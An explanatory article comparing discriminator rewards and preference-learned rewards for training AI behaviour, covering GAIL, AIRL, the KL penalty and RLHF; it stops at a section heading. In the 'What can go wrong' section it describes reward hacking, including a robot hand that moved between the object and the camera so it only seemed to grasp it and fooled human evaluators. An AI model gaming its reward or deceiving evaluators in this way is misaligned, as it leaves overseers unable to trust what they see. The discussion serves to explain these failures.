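# Discriminator rewards and preference rewards as ways to train aligned behaviour

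## Two kinds of learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system produces some behaviour, a function assigns it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more probable. The function is easy to write for a board game, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Nobody knows how to write it for most of what people want from an AI assistant, so developers instead fit a function to data from people, and its output is called a learned reward.

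Developers can fit a learned reward to two main kinds of data. Demonstrations are examples of the wanted behaviour, produced by a person or a stronger model, and a reward learned from them is high when behaviour looks like a demonstration. Comparisons are judgements of which of two pieces of behaviour is better, and a reward learned from them is high when people would probably prefer the behaviour to the alternatives. The two rewards can favour different behaviour, and training on them can go wrong in different ways.

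### Why the reward has to come from data

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) consider training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A person can immediately recognize a clean table, but it is not clear how to write a reward for either task as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A crude approximation is easy to write, but a robot trained on it will often get a high reward without doing what the person wanted.

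A blog post on the same project, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), gives rough numbers for this gap. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, each a choice between two short video clips, which took an evaluator less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a backflip they considered much less elegant. The comparison is mainly illustrative, because it covers one movement and was judged by the people who built the method.

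Text generation also lacks a reward specified in advance. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe it as a decision problem in which everything but the reward is known. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the effect of the action is to add that token to the end of the text. For some tasks, a verifier (a program such as a set of unit tests) can check whether an answer is correct, and developers can use the result as a reward for training. But Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right in the Right Way* that a bug fix can pass every test and still replace a whole function with code the programmer no longer recognizes.

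People can sometimes recognize good behaviour that they can't demonstrate. For example, they can rarely show how to move a robot with many joints and a non-human shape, but they can say which of two attempts looks better. Christiano and colleagues give this as a reason to learn from comparisons. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) object in *Escaping the Verifier* that collecting preferences is often slow and expensive, while expert answers already exist in large numbers, for instance as highly upvoted replies on Stack Exchange.

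### Copying demonstrations

The system in training is the policy, written π: a rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability. A language model is a policy. Demonstrations come from a distribution too, the reference distribution μ, because competent people answer the same prompt in different ways. A toy case is enough to calculate with. Suppose that a prompt has three kinds of answer, A, B and C, and that demonstrators and the untrained policy give them with these probabilities:

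| Answer | Demonstrators (μ) | Untrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 |

These numbers measure how often demonstrators give each answer, not how good it is. Demonstrators give A most often, but raters might still prefer B, and the occasional C may be a mistake or a legitimate minority view.

The simplest way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which needs no reward. It goes through each demonstration one token at a time and raises the probability that the policy gives to the token that came next. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it would change the policy's probabilities from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which already match the demonstrations perfectly.

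There is no reason to use reinforcement learning for three answers, but it helps with long outputs. During fine-tuning, each token follows text that a demonstrator wrote, whereas in use it follows text that the policy wrote, including its mistakes. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain that copying single steps in this way lets errors compound and tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. Models that reason before answering are also hard to fine-tune, because demonstrations usually contain only the final answer and a huge number of chains of reasoning could lead to it. Cai and colleagues note that fine-tuning on the answer alone would require a sum over all those chains, which nobody can compute. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because the policy trains on its own output and the reward can depend on the answer alone.

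### Rewarding resemblance

A discriminator, written D, is a classifier that estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. A discriminator reward is a reward computed from D. The training loop, much as *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) lays it out, repeats three steps:

1. The current policy produces a batch of behaviour.
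2. The algorithm updates the discriminator on a mixture of that batch and the demonstrations, with the true origin of each item as the label.
3. The algorithm updates the policy by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for items to which D gives a higher probability of being demonstrations.

In the toy case, the first batch contains far more C answers than the demonstrations do, so a C probably came from the policy and gets a low reward. An A probably came from a demonstrator and gets a high reward, so the policy shifts towards A. As the policy's frequencies approach the demonstrators' 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the kind of answer becomes less useful for identifying its source. When the frequencies match exactly, even the best possible discriminator gives every answer a probability of one half of having come from a demonstrator, and the reward no longer favours any answer.

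Papers differ in how they turn D into a reward. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses D itself, while *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses log D. Another common choice is –log(1 – D). All three rise with D, but they differ in how strongly they penalise or reward its extreme values. Ho and Ermon (2016) label D the other way round, so their policy tries to make it small.

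### Rewarding a high score

The other loop starts from comparisons. People look at pairs of outputs and say which is better, and a reward model learns to give each output a number, its preference score r, that accounts for their choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

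P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(–(r₁ – r₂)))

Under a preference reward model, two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to produce answers with high scores.

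The best-known version for language models comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Hired labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on all the pairs implied by each ranking. They then ran reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's score as the reward. Most preference training for language models thus uses demonstrations as well, but only to give the policy a reasonable starting point, after which it is trained on a reward learned from comparisons.

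Developers can freeze a reward model while the policy trains, or refit it to the policy's latest outputs. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) say the main contrast between the two approaches is that a conventional reward model is typically frozen, while a discriminator changes along with the policy. That seems a fair description of common practice, but either kind of reward can be frozen or refitted. Christiano and colleagues trained robots on a preference score that they kept refitting to new comparisons, and Wiliński and colleagues also test a frozen discriminator.

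### The KL penalty

Both loops usually include a restraint. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the anchor policy π₀ (many papers call it the reference policy), and charge the policy for leaving it. The training algorithm then maximizes

average reward – β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own answers y, and β sets the price. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reasons for staying close: to prevent reward hacking, of which more below, and to keep the model's language fluent.

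If the anchor is the untrained policy from the toy case, a policy that matches the demonstrators has a divergence from it of 0.6 ln 3 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of ln 5, about 1.61. One that always answers C has a divergence of only ln 2, about 0.69, because C was already the untrained policy's most common answer. Switching from the untrained policy to always answering A is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.16 when β is 0.1, or by more than 1.61 when β is 1.

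The penalty measures distance from the anchor, which is the policy's starting point and here gives C half the time. The anchor is easy to confuse with the reference distribution, but they are different. If developers first fine-tune on the demonstrations and use the result as the anchor, the two move closer together, and the penalty itself becomes a weak form of imitation.

### A short history

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of finding a reward function under which an expert's observed behaviour would be the best choice. Many later methods needed a lot of computation because they ran reinforcement learning repeatedly inside the search for the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained an image generator against a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell generated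 images from real ones. Such systems are known as GANs. Ho and Ermon applied the idea to simulated physical control in 2016 with a method called GAIL, and a close relative, AIRL, followed in 2017. Also in 2017, Christiano and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind showed that human comparisons of their behaviour could train simulated robots and Atari players, with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

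Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on human feedback, and labellers preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns its reward from comparisons, became standard practice for language models. A few groups tried discriminators on smaller language models between 2018 and 2021, but the approach mostly fell out of favour, as Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) remark in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. Theirs was one of three papers that brought it back in November 2025. In the other two, Ye and colleagues used a discriminator to train small models on the answers of a large one, and Cai and colleagues used one to teach reasoning without a verifier. More papers followed from July to October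 2026, including those by Damani and colleagues, Wiliński and colleagues, and Bou and colleagues. The language models trained this way are still small by current standards; the largest that Ye and colleagues trained has 14 billion parameters.

### What can go wrong

A reward is non-stationary if it changes during training, so that the same behaviour earns different amounts at different times. Refitting a discriminator makes its reward non-stationary. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends explicitly on which policy outputs the discriminator was trained against, and *GLARE* (2026), which applies the method to forecasting social dynamics, warns against treating the score as a measure of quality that holds for any policy. Preference rewards also change when they are refitted, and Christiano and colleagues chose their reinforcement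 learning algorithm partly because it is robust to a changing reward.

Mode collapse is the loss of variety when a policy concentrates on a few kinds of output. A policy that always answers A has collapsed, even if A is the best answer. Goodfellow and colleagues described the problem when they introduced GANs. They called it "the Helvetica scenario" and attributed it to training the generator too long without updating the discriminator.

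Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, is raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. In an early case from OpenAI, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between it and the camera, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. The human evaluators approved, so the error was already in their comparisons before any reward model learned from them. Exploitation and collapse can also occur together. Wu and colleagues trained a system to accompany live melodies and found that, without a discriminator, it repeated a few simple chords, which scored well for harmony but made dull music.

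Any learned reward is probably wrong somewhere. Training that maximizes a score pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. Training that matches a distribution stops favouring an answer once the policy gives it as often as the demonstrators do. But it also reproduces the demonstrators' faults, including the one answer in ten that may be a bad C, and it can correct only the differences that the discriminator detects. The safety question is therefore when matching a reference distribution is safer than maximizing a learned score, and how much competence is lost by matching.

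## The case for rewarding resemblance to demonstrations

Supporters of discriminator rewards usually start from qualities that nobody can list. Damani and colleagues give readable code, clear explanations and coherent style as examples. These qualities have no reference answer to check against, and no single number captures them, but they appear as a consistent pattern across many examples of human writing. A discriminator can learn this pattern without anyone naming it. The discriminator's output is also a single number, but it depends on what the policy currently does.

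Suppose one human story in fifty opens with a storm, but a policy in training has come to open half its stories with one. If raters like storms, a frozen preference model keeps giving these stories high scores. When a discriminator is refitted, 25 of every 26 stormy openings in its training data now come from the policy, so its estimate of the probability that such a story is human falls to about 4%. Damani and colleagues expect this to work against mode collapse in general, since any feature that is much more common in the policy's output than in human writing helps the discriminator tell them apart. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the arrangement to counterfeiters and police, who each improve in response to the other.

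Supporters also object to comparisons as data. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, point out that one language model usually writes both answers in a pair, which makes the judgements uncertain and noisy. Training works best when annotators keep labelling new outputs, which is expensive. Turning choices into scores requires an assumption, such as the Bradley-Terry model, that may be false. Privacy can also be an obstacle. A hospital may be unable to show patient records to outside annotators, but it already holds years of doctors' prescriptions, which are demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar overstate their case when they write that demonstrations always have higher quality and less noise. The hospital's records also contain its mistakes, and matching them assumes that what the demonstrators did is what the developers want.

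### Why the policy ends up matching

The discriminator trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs. Its training maximizes

average of log D(y) over demonstrations + average of log(1 – D(y)) over policy outputs

which is the standard cross-entropy loss for a two-way classifier with the sign reversed. A particular answer y contributes μ(y) log D(y) + π(y) log(1 – D(y)) to this sum. The contribution is largest where its slope, μ(y)/D(y) – π(y)/(1 – D(y)), is zero, so the best possible discriminator is

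D*(y) = μ(y) / (μ(y) + π(y))

In the toy case from the previous section, demonstrators give answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the untrained policy gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. D* is therefore 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 for C. One common reward is the logit, log D – log(1 – D), which for the best discriminator equals log(μ/π). The table shows how it changes with the policy:

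| Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (untrained) | 1.10 | 0 | –1.61 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 (halfway) | 0.41 | 0 | –1.10 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (matching) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 (too much A) | –0.41 | 1.79 | 0.69 |

The last row shows what supporters mean when they say that the target is a distribution and not a maximum. A is still the demonstrators' favourite answer, but the policy now gives it too often, so A earns less than C. This depends on developers refitting the reward. If they froze it at the values in the first row, the policy that maximized it would always answer A.

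Goodfellow and colleagues proved in 2014 that matching is the only solution of the idealized game. Putting D* back into the discriminator's objective gives

–log 4 + 2 × JS(μ, π)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To calculate it, take the even mixture of the two distributions, find the KL divergence of each distribution from the mixture, and average the two results. In the toy case the mixture is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the divergence is 0.125. The discriminator's best score is then –1.14, slightly better than the –1.39 it would get by always answering one half. The policy trains to push that best score down. The score can't go below –log 4, and it gets there only when JS is zero, which happens only when π equals μ.

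The proof assumes a perfect discriminator at every step and small changes made directly to the policy's probabilities, and real training has neither. Goodfellow and colleagues note that fitting the discriminator fully at every step would take too much computation and, with a finite set of demonstrations, would cause it to overfit. An overfitted discriminator could memorize the demonstrations and give a good answer a low reward merely because it is new. The researchers alternate short updates instead, and for neural networks they rely on good results in practice rather than a guarantee.

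### GAIL

Ho and Ermon developed this game from inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers first recover a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) from the expert's behaviour and then train a policy on it. Ho and Ermon asked what policy these two steps would produce, and whether they could train that policy directly.

Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

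ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γᵗ P(state at time t is s)

The discount factor γ, a little below 1, gives later steps less weight. For a driving policy, one entry in the occupancy measure might record how often the car is near the left edge of its lane while the driver steers right. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's has recovered the expert's policy.

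Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning looks for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The measure of closeness depends on the regularizer, a penalty that restrains the choice of cost function. Without a regularizer, the match must be exact, which is useless with a finite number of demonstrations because most combinations of state and action never occur in them and the learner would have to avoid them all. Earlier methods restricted the cost function to a weighted sum of hand-picked features. They could handle large problems but failed to imitate the expert when the features missed something the expert cared about. Ho and Ermon chose a regularizer that measures closeness by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which a discriminator can estimate from samples. The resulting algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning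 (GAIL), runs the three-step loop from the previous section on state-action pairs (a state that the policy visited and the action it took there). The discriminator takes one gradient step in each round, and a limit on the size of each policy update keeps noisy estimates from moving the policy too far.

They tested GAIL on nine simulated control problems, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid with 17 controls run. The experts were themselves policies trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true cost, and each demonstration was a sequence of about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives some of the average scores, where higher is better:

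| Task | Demonstrations | Plain copying | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | –494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | –11 | –67 | –4 |

GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the larger tasks, even with the fewest demonstrations. The exception was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse on Reacher than a random policy, while plain copying came close to the expert.

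GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. The smallest Humanoid demonstration set held about 4,000 state-action pairs, and training on it used 75 million pairs generated by the policy. Ho and Ermon say that GAIL needed about as much interaction as training the expert on the true cost function.

A larger worry is that the expert demonstrations came from machines. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks, some with demonstrations from human operators, and found that how well these methods performed and how design choices ranked both depended on where the demonstrations came from. It concludes that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. The 2016 results therefore show that GAIL can recover the kind of policy that reinforcement learning produces, but they are weaker evidence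 that it can recover a person's policy.

### Why copying drifts and matching corrects it

With unlimited data, plain copying and GAIL would both recover the expert exactly. With limited data, GAIL has an advantage because the errors of plain copying compound. As Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, a small mistake takes the policy slightly outside the states that the expert visited, where further mistakes are more likely, and these take it further out. A policy with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in a hundred steps, and the demonstrations may contain no example of how to recover.

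A discriminator reward applies to the states that the policy reaches. An expert driver is rarely on the hard shoulder, so the reward is low there, and reinforcement learning makes the steering that led there less likely. The policy can also learn to steer back without seeing a demonstration of the recovery, because returning to the lane raises the reward again.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, tested this explanation against another. Plain copying and GAIL-style methods differ in which states they train on, but they also minimize different divergences, and either difference could explain the results. They built FAIRL, which minimizes the same type of divergence as plain copying (the forward KL, defined below) but also matches the states visited. On four simulated robots, with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, FAIRL did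 about as well as an existing discriminator method, and both beat copying by a wide margin. On HalfCheetah, for example, copying never scored above 900, while the other two scored around 8,000. This is good evidence that matching the states explains the advantage over copying, at least for robots.

Ho and Ermon suggested copying the demonstrations first and then switching to a discriminator, but for robots this helps surprisingly little. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to the reward. The copied policy is decent, but training it on the reward from a new, random discriminator soon ruins it. They propose deriving the starting reward from the copied policy too.

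Practice is easier for language models. As Sun and van der Schaar point out, the effect of each token is known in advance, so a model can generate as many practice answers as its developers can pay for. The developers don't have to build a simulator or risk damaging a robot.

### AIRL and rewards that can be used again

Once a policy trained with GAIL matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half for every input, so it no longer provides a useful reward. *f-IRL* (2020) concludes that GAIL and several related methods do not recover a reward function. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to train a different robot on the same task, or the same robot after an accident.

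Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by building the policy's own probabilities into the discriminator. Their method, AIRL, uses

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Training fits only f, since the policy's probability π(a | s) is already known. The formula has the same form as D* = μ/(μ + π), with exp(f) in place of μ. The reward is the logit, which equals f − log π(a | s).

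In the toy case, f ends up as the logarithm of the demonstrators' probabilities: –0.51 for A, –1.20 for B and –2.30 for C. When the policy matches those probabilities, subtracting log π makes the full reward zero for every answer, but developers can still keep f. They would have to use it carefully, because a policy that maximized f alone would always answer A. A matching policy maximizes the expected reward only if the reward includes the –log π term, which rewards variety.

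In tasks with many steps, f mixes what the expert wanted with facts about the training environment. If the expert always goes left around a wall, the fitted f may reward going left, even though the expert only wanted to reach the goal. This happens because different rewards can lead to the same best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(next state) – Φ(current state) to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged, because whatever the policy gains on entering a state is cancelled when it leaves. This is called reward shaping, and demonstrations from one environment aren't enough to tell a shaped reward from the original. In a different environment, though, the shaped reward may favour the wrong behaviour.

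Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) – h(s)

The terms in h are there to absorb the shaping, so that g can be the reusable reward. They proved that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and g takes only the state as input.
- Actions have deterministic effects.
- Every state is connected to every other by a chain in which neighbouring states can both follow directly from some common state.

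The proof also assumes that the expert is optimal in the sense that its probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with how good the action is, so it still sometimes chooses worse ones.

They then tested whether the reward transfers. In a small maze, they learned a reward with the gap on one side of a wall and trained a new policy with the gap on the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In a harder test, they learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward turned the ant around, crawled with the other two legs, and scored 130. The policy GAIL had learned on the original ant scored –59. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, so the transferred reward still fell well short of the true one.

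Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance where no transfer is needed. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that building log π into the discriminator, which keeps f from vanishing, significantly hurt imitation.

Later work has narrowed the claim more than refuted it. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-examines it with random matrix theory and restates the condition that the true reward must depend on the state alone. Xu and colleagues stress that without such restrictions nobody can recover the true reward, even with complete knowledge of the expert and the environment. They also show that this often doesn't matter, because two policies differ in value by the same amount under a shaped reward as under the original.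 A shaped reward, such as the logarithm of the expert's probabilities, is therefore good enough for training in the original environment.

This last result is perhaps the most useful for language models and the easiest to misread. It depends on the exponential rule, under which demonstrators give better answers more often. If they give A most often because it is easiest to write, log μ still ranks it first, and AIRL recovers a reward for being typical. Fu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because text generation fails its third condition. A text has only one possible predecessor, the same text without its last token, so the chains connect only texts that are identical up to that token.

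### Turning the discriminator into a reward

The previous section mentioned several ways to turn D into a reward. With the best discriminator, they give these values in the toy case:

| Reward | A | B | C | Every answer, once the policy matches | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | Vincze–Le Cam |
| log D | –0.29 | –0.69 | –1.79 | –0.69 | no standard name |
| –log(1 – D) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.69 | Jensen-Shannon |
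| logit | 1.10 | 0 | –1.61 | 0 | reverse KL |

GAIL's original reward is –log(1 – D), if D stands for the probability that a sample is a demonstration. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead describe it as log D, and this discrepancy is part of the reason the literature disagrees about GAIL's behaviour. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two rewards. The original mainly encourages behaviour that the policy shows too rarely, while log D mainly discourages behaviour that it shows too often. AIRL's reward, the logit of D, does both. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) adds that AIRL minimizes the reverse KL, but with a reward subtly different from the one the strict adversarial derivation gives.

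All the divergences in the table are zero only at a perfect match, so the choice among them matters most when the policy can't match the demonstrations perfectly. The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ μ), averages over the policy's outputs, and the forward KL, KL(μ ‖ π), averages over the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar show that supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL. A policy that always answers A is closer to the demonstrators than the untrained policy is when measured by the reverse KL (0.51 against 0.59), but further away when measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.16 against 0.13). Its forward KL is infinite because it never gives B or C. A developer worried about collapse should probably care which divergence the training minimizes.

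Knowing which divergence a reward corresponds to is not enough to predict what training does, as FAIRL shows. Its reward is –ℓ exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the logit, and the average of this reward is exactly minus the forward KL. But in the toy case it gives –3.30 to A and 0.32 to C, so the first update would move the policy towards C, which it already overuses. This happens because each policy update treats the discriminator as fixed, and so doesn't follow the slope of the average. FAIRL did well in Ghasemipour and colleagues' own tests, but *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found it much worse than log D, –log(1 – D) and the logit. That paper suspected the very large values that the exponential can produce, though the toy case suggests they may not be the only problem.

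Damani and colleagues chose D itself as the reward partly because it stays between 0 and 1, so one odd answer can't dominate an update. Log D and –log(1 – D) are unbounded, but log D can separate answers that are all bad. If two early answers have D of 0.001 and 0.0001, log D gives them rewards of –6.9 and –9.2, while D and –log(1 – D) give both almost the same reward, near zero. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended log D early in training for a similar reason.

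The sign of the reward matters when a task can end early. –log(1 – D) is always positive, so a robot that stays upright keeps collecting it, however it moves. If the reward is log D, which is always negative, the robot does best by falling over quickly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) calls the first effect survival bias. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, –log(1 – D) did much better than the alternatives on tasks where the robot could fall, but this advantage disappeared after a correction that removes the incentive to prolong an episode, so much of the apparent imitation had come from rewarding survival. A language model that gets one reward per complete answer avoids the problem, but rewarding every token would make it favour long or short answers, depending on the reward's sign.

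With the correction in place, the logit reward worked best for machine demonstrations and –log(1 – D) for human ones. In the same experiments, the scaling of the networks' inputs often mattered more than the reward or the learning algorithm. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to evolve reward formulas instead of deriving one from a divergence, and kept the formulas that produced policies closest to the expert. The best formula outperformed the standard rewards on tasks not used in the search, but training with it is not guaranteed to converge.

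### What the discriminator receives

A discriminator can train a policy to match demonstrations only on the features it receives as input. Suppose that in the toy case it receives only whether an answer is C. It can train the policy to give C one time in ten, but it can't distinguish A from B, so both earn the same reward. A policy that gives A with probability 0.36 and B with probability 0.54 would match the demonstrations as far as the discriminator can detect, although demonstrators give A twice as often as B.

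Robotics researchers have used this freedom for years. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) gives the discriminator pairs of successive states without the actions, so the policy learns to reproduce the changes between states and has to find actions that produce them. This makes demonstrations usable when nobody recorded the actions. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that leaving out the actions usually hurts performance only slightly. In one task, opening a door with a robotic hand, ignoring the human operators' actions even improved performance.

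Ghasemipour and colleagues went further and used no demonstrator. They specified target distributions by hand, using a short script that placed lines and points in space, and trained simulated arms to visit those places with the right frequencies. One arm learned to trace a wave on an imaginary cylinder, and another learned to push an object, though far less well than with reinforcement learning and a proper reward. They caution that two different policies can visit the same states equally often, so matching states doesn't guarantee matching behaviour.

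The length of the discriminator's input also matters. A discriminator that receives a whole sequence of behaviour can use information about how the parts fit together, but it has fewer examples to train on. Fu and colleagues found that one trained on whole sequences overfitted easily and worked only on the simplest of their standard tasks. Barde and colleagues offer versions that use full sequences, shorter windows or single steps. The shorter versions are often more practical, but they assume that the policy and the expert start each window from the same distribution of states, which is false until the policy matches the expert.

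Damani and colleagues argue that giving a discriminator the full text often gives it too much information. It can then tell human writing from model writing by length, favourite words or formatting, and the policy learns to imitate those. They therefore first apply a feature map φ, a function that extracts the properties they want to match, and give the discriminator only its output. For stories, φ is a language model that writes a compressed description of each story, so the policy has to match the distribution of these descriptions rather than the exact wording.

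This solves a real problem but weakens the original case. Although nobody has to list the qualities of a good story, someone still has to decide what goes into the description, and any quality it leaves out isn't rewarded. In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, φ removes the model's reasoning and passes on only the repaired program, because the human demonstrations contain no reasoning to compare it with. The discriminator can make the repair look like a person's work, but it doesn't directly reward the reasoning that produced it.

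## The case for maximizing a score learned from preferences

A policy that perfectly matches its demonstrators repeats their mistakes as often as they make them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers about it. Similarly, a programming assistant should recognize common mistakes, but the code it writes should resemble the best in its training data, which may be rare.

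A preference score can make that selection. In the toy case, demonstrators give answer B only three times in ten. If raters like B best, a policy trained on their preferences can give it much more often, while a policy trained to match the demonstrators is limited to their rate. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, add that training a model to copy human text doesn't distinguish a serious error, such as a made-up fact, from a harmless choice of synonym. They also say that imitating human driving may be substantially less safe than driving in the way people prefer. This is plausible, since many people who speed would not choose a car that speeds for them.

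### Judging and producing

The position rests on an explicit assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A person has to know which moves lead to a win to demonstrate good play in Go, but only has to see who won to judge a game. Reinforcement learning then finds out which moves were responsible. Leike and colleagues want to leave room for solutions like Move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned a game in favour of the Go program AlphaGo. They expect that training on demonstrations will not usually produce behaviour far beyond human ability.

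Comparisons also include answers that a person judged worse than an alternative, whereas demonstrations contain no negative examples. A discriminator is trained on negative examples too, but they are whatever the policy produced, including any answers that were better than the demonstrations.

Leike and colleagues see a further advantage in keeping the reward separate from the policy. When a system misbehaves, developers can check whether the reward model gave the misbehaviour a high score or whether the policy failed to pursue a good reward. This check is easiest when the reward model is frozen.

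### From comparisons to scores

Developers first sample several answers to the same prompt, usually from a policy already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and ask people which is best. They ask for choices instead of scores because people find it much easier to compare things consistently than to score them consistently. Christiano and colleagues found this with video clips, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the same experience with text.

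The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number instead of predicting the next token. For each comparison, training reduces the Bradley-Terry loss

loss = –log σ(r_w – r_l)

where r_w is the score of the answer that the person chose, r_l is the score of the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the choice that the person made.

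Suppose a rater prefers B to A, but the reward model currently gives B a score of 0.2 and A a score of 0.5. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is σ(–0.3), or 43%, and the loss is 0.85. The loss falls at a rate of 1 – 0.43 = 0.57 as B's score rises or A's score falls. If one training step moved each score by 0.57, B would have 0.77 and A would have –0.07. The predicted probability would then be 70% and the loss 0.36, and the next step would be smaller because the prediction is less wrong. In practice, each step adjusts the network's weights, so it also changes the scores of similar answers that nobody has compared. The reward model needs this generalization to judge new output.

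Raters often disagree, and the gap between two scores reflects how they split. If 73 raters in 100 choose B over A, the loss is lowest when B scores about 1 point more. The gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much better it is. Two essays that differ only by one spelling mistake could get very different scores, because nearly everyone would choose the correct one. A serious but controversial difference could produce almost no gap.

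Ranking several answers at once takes less effort per comparison than judging each pair separately. When Ouyang and colleagues asked a labeller to rank nine answers, they obtained 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt. The reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together.

### Training against the scores

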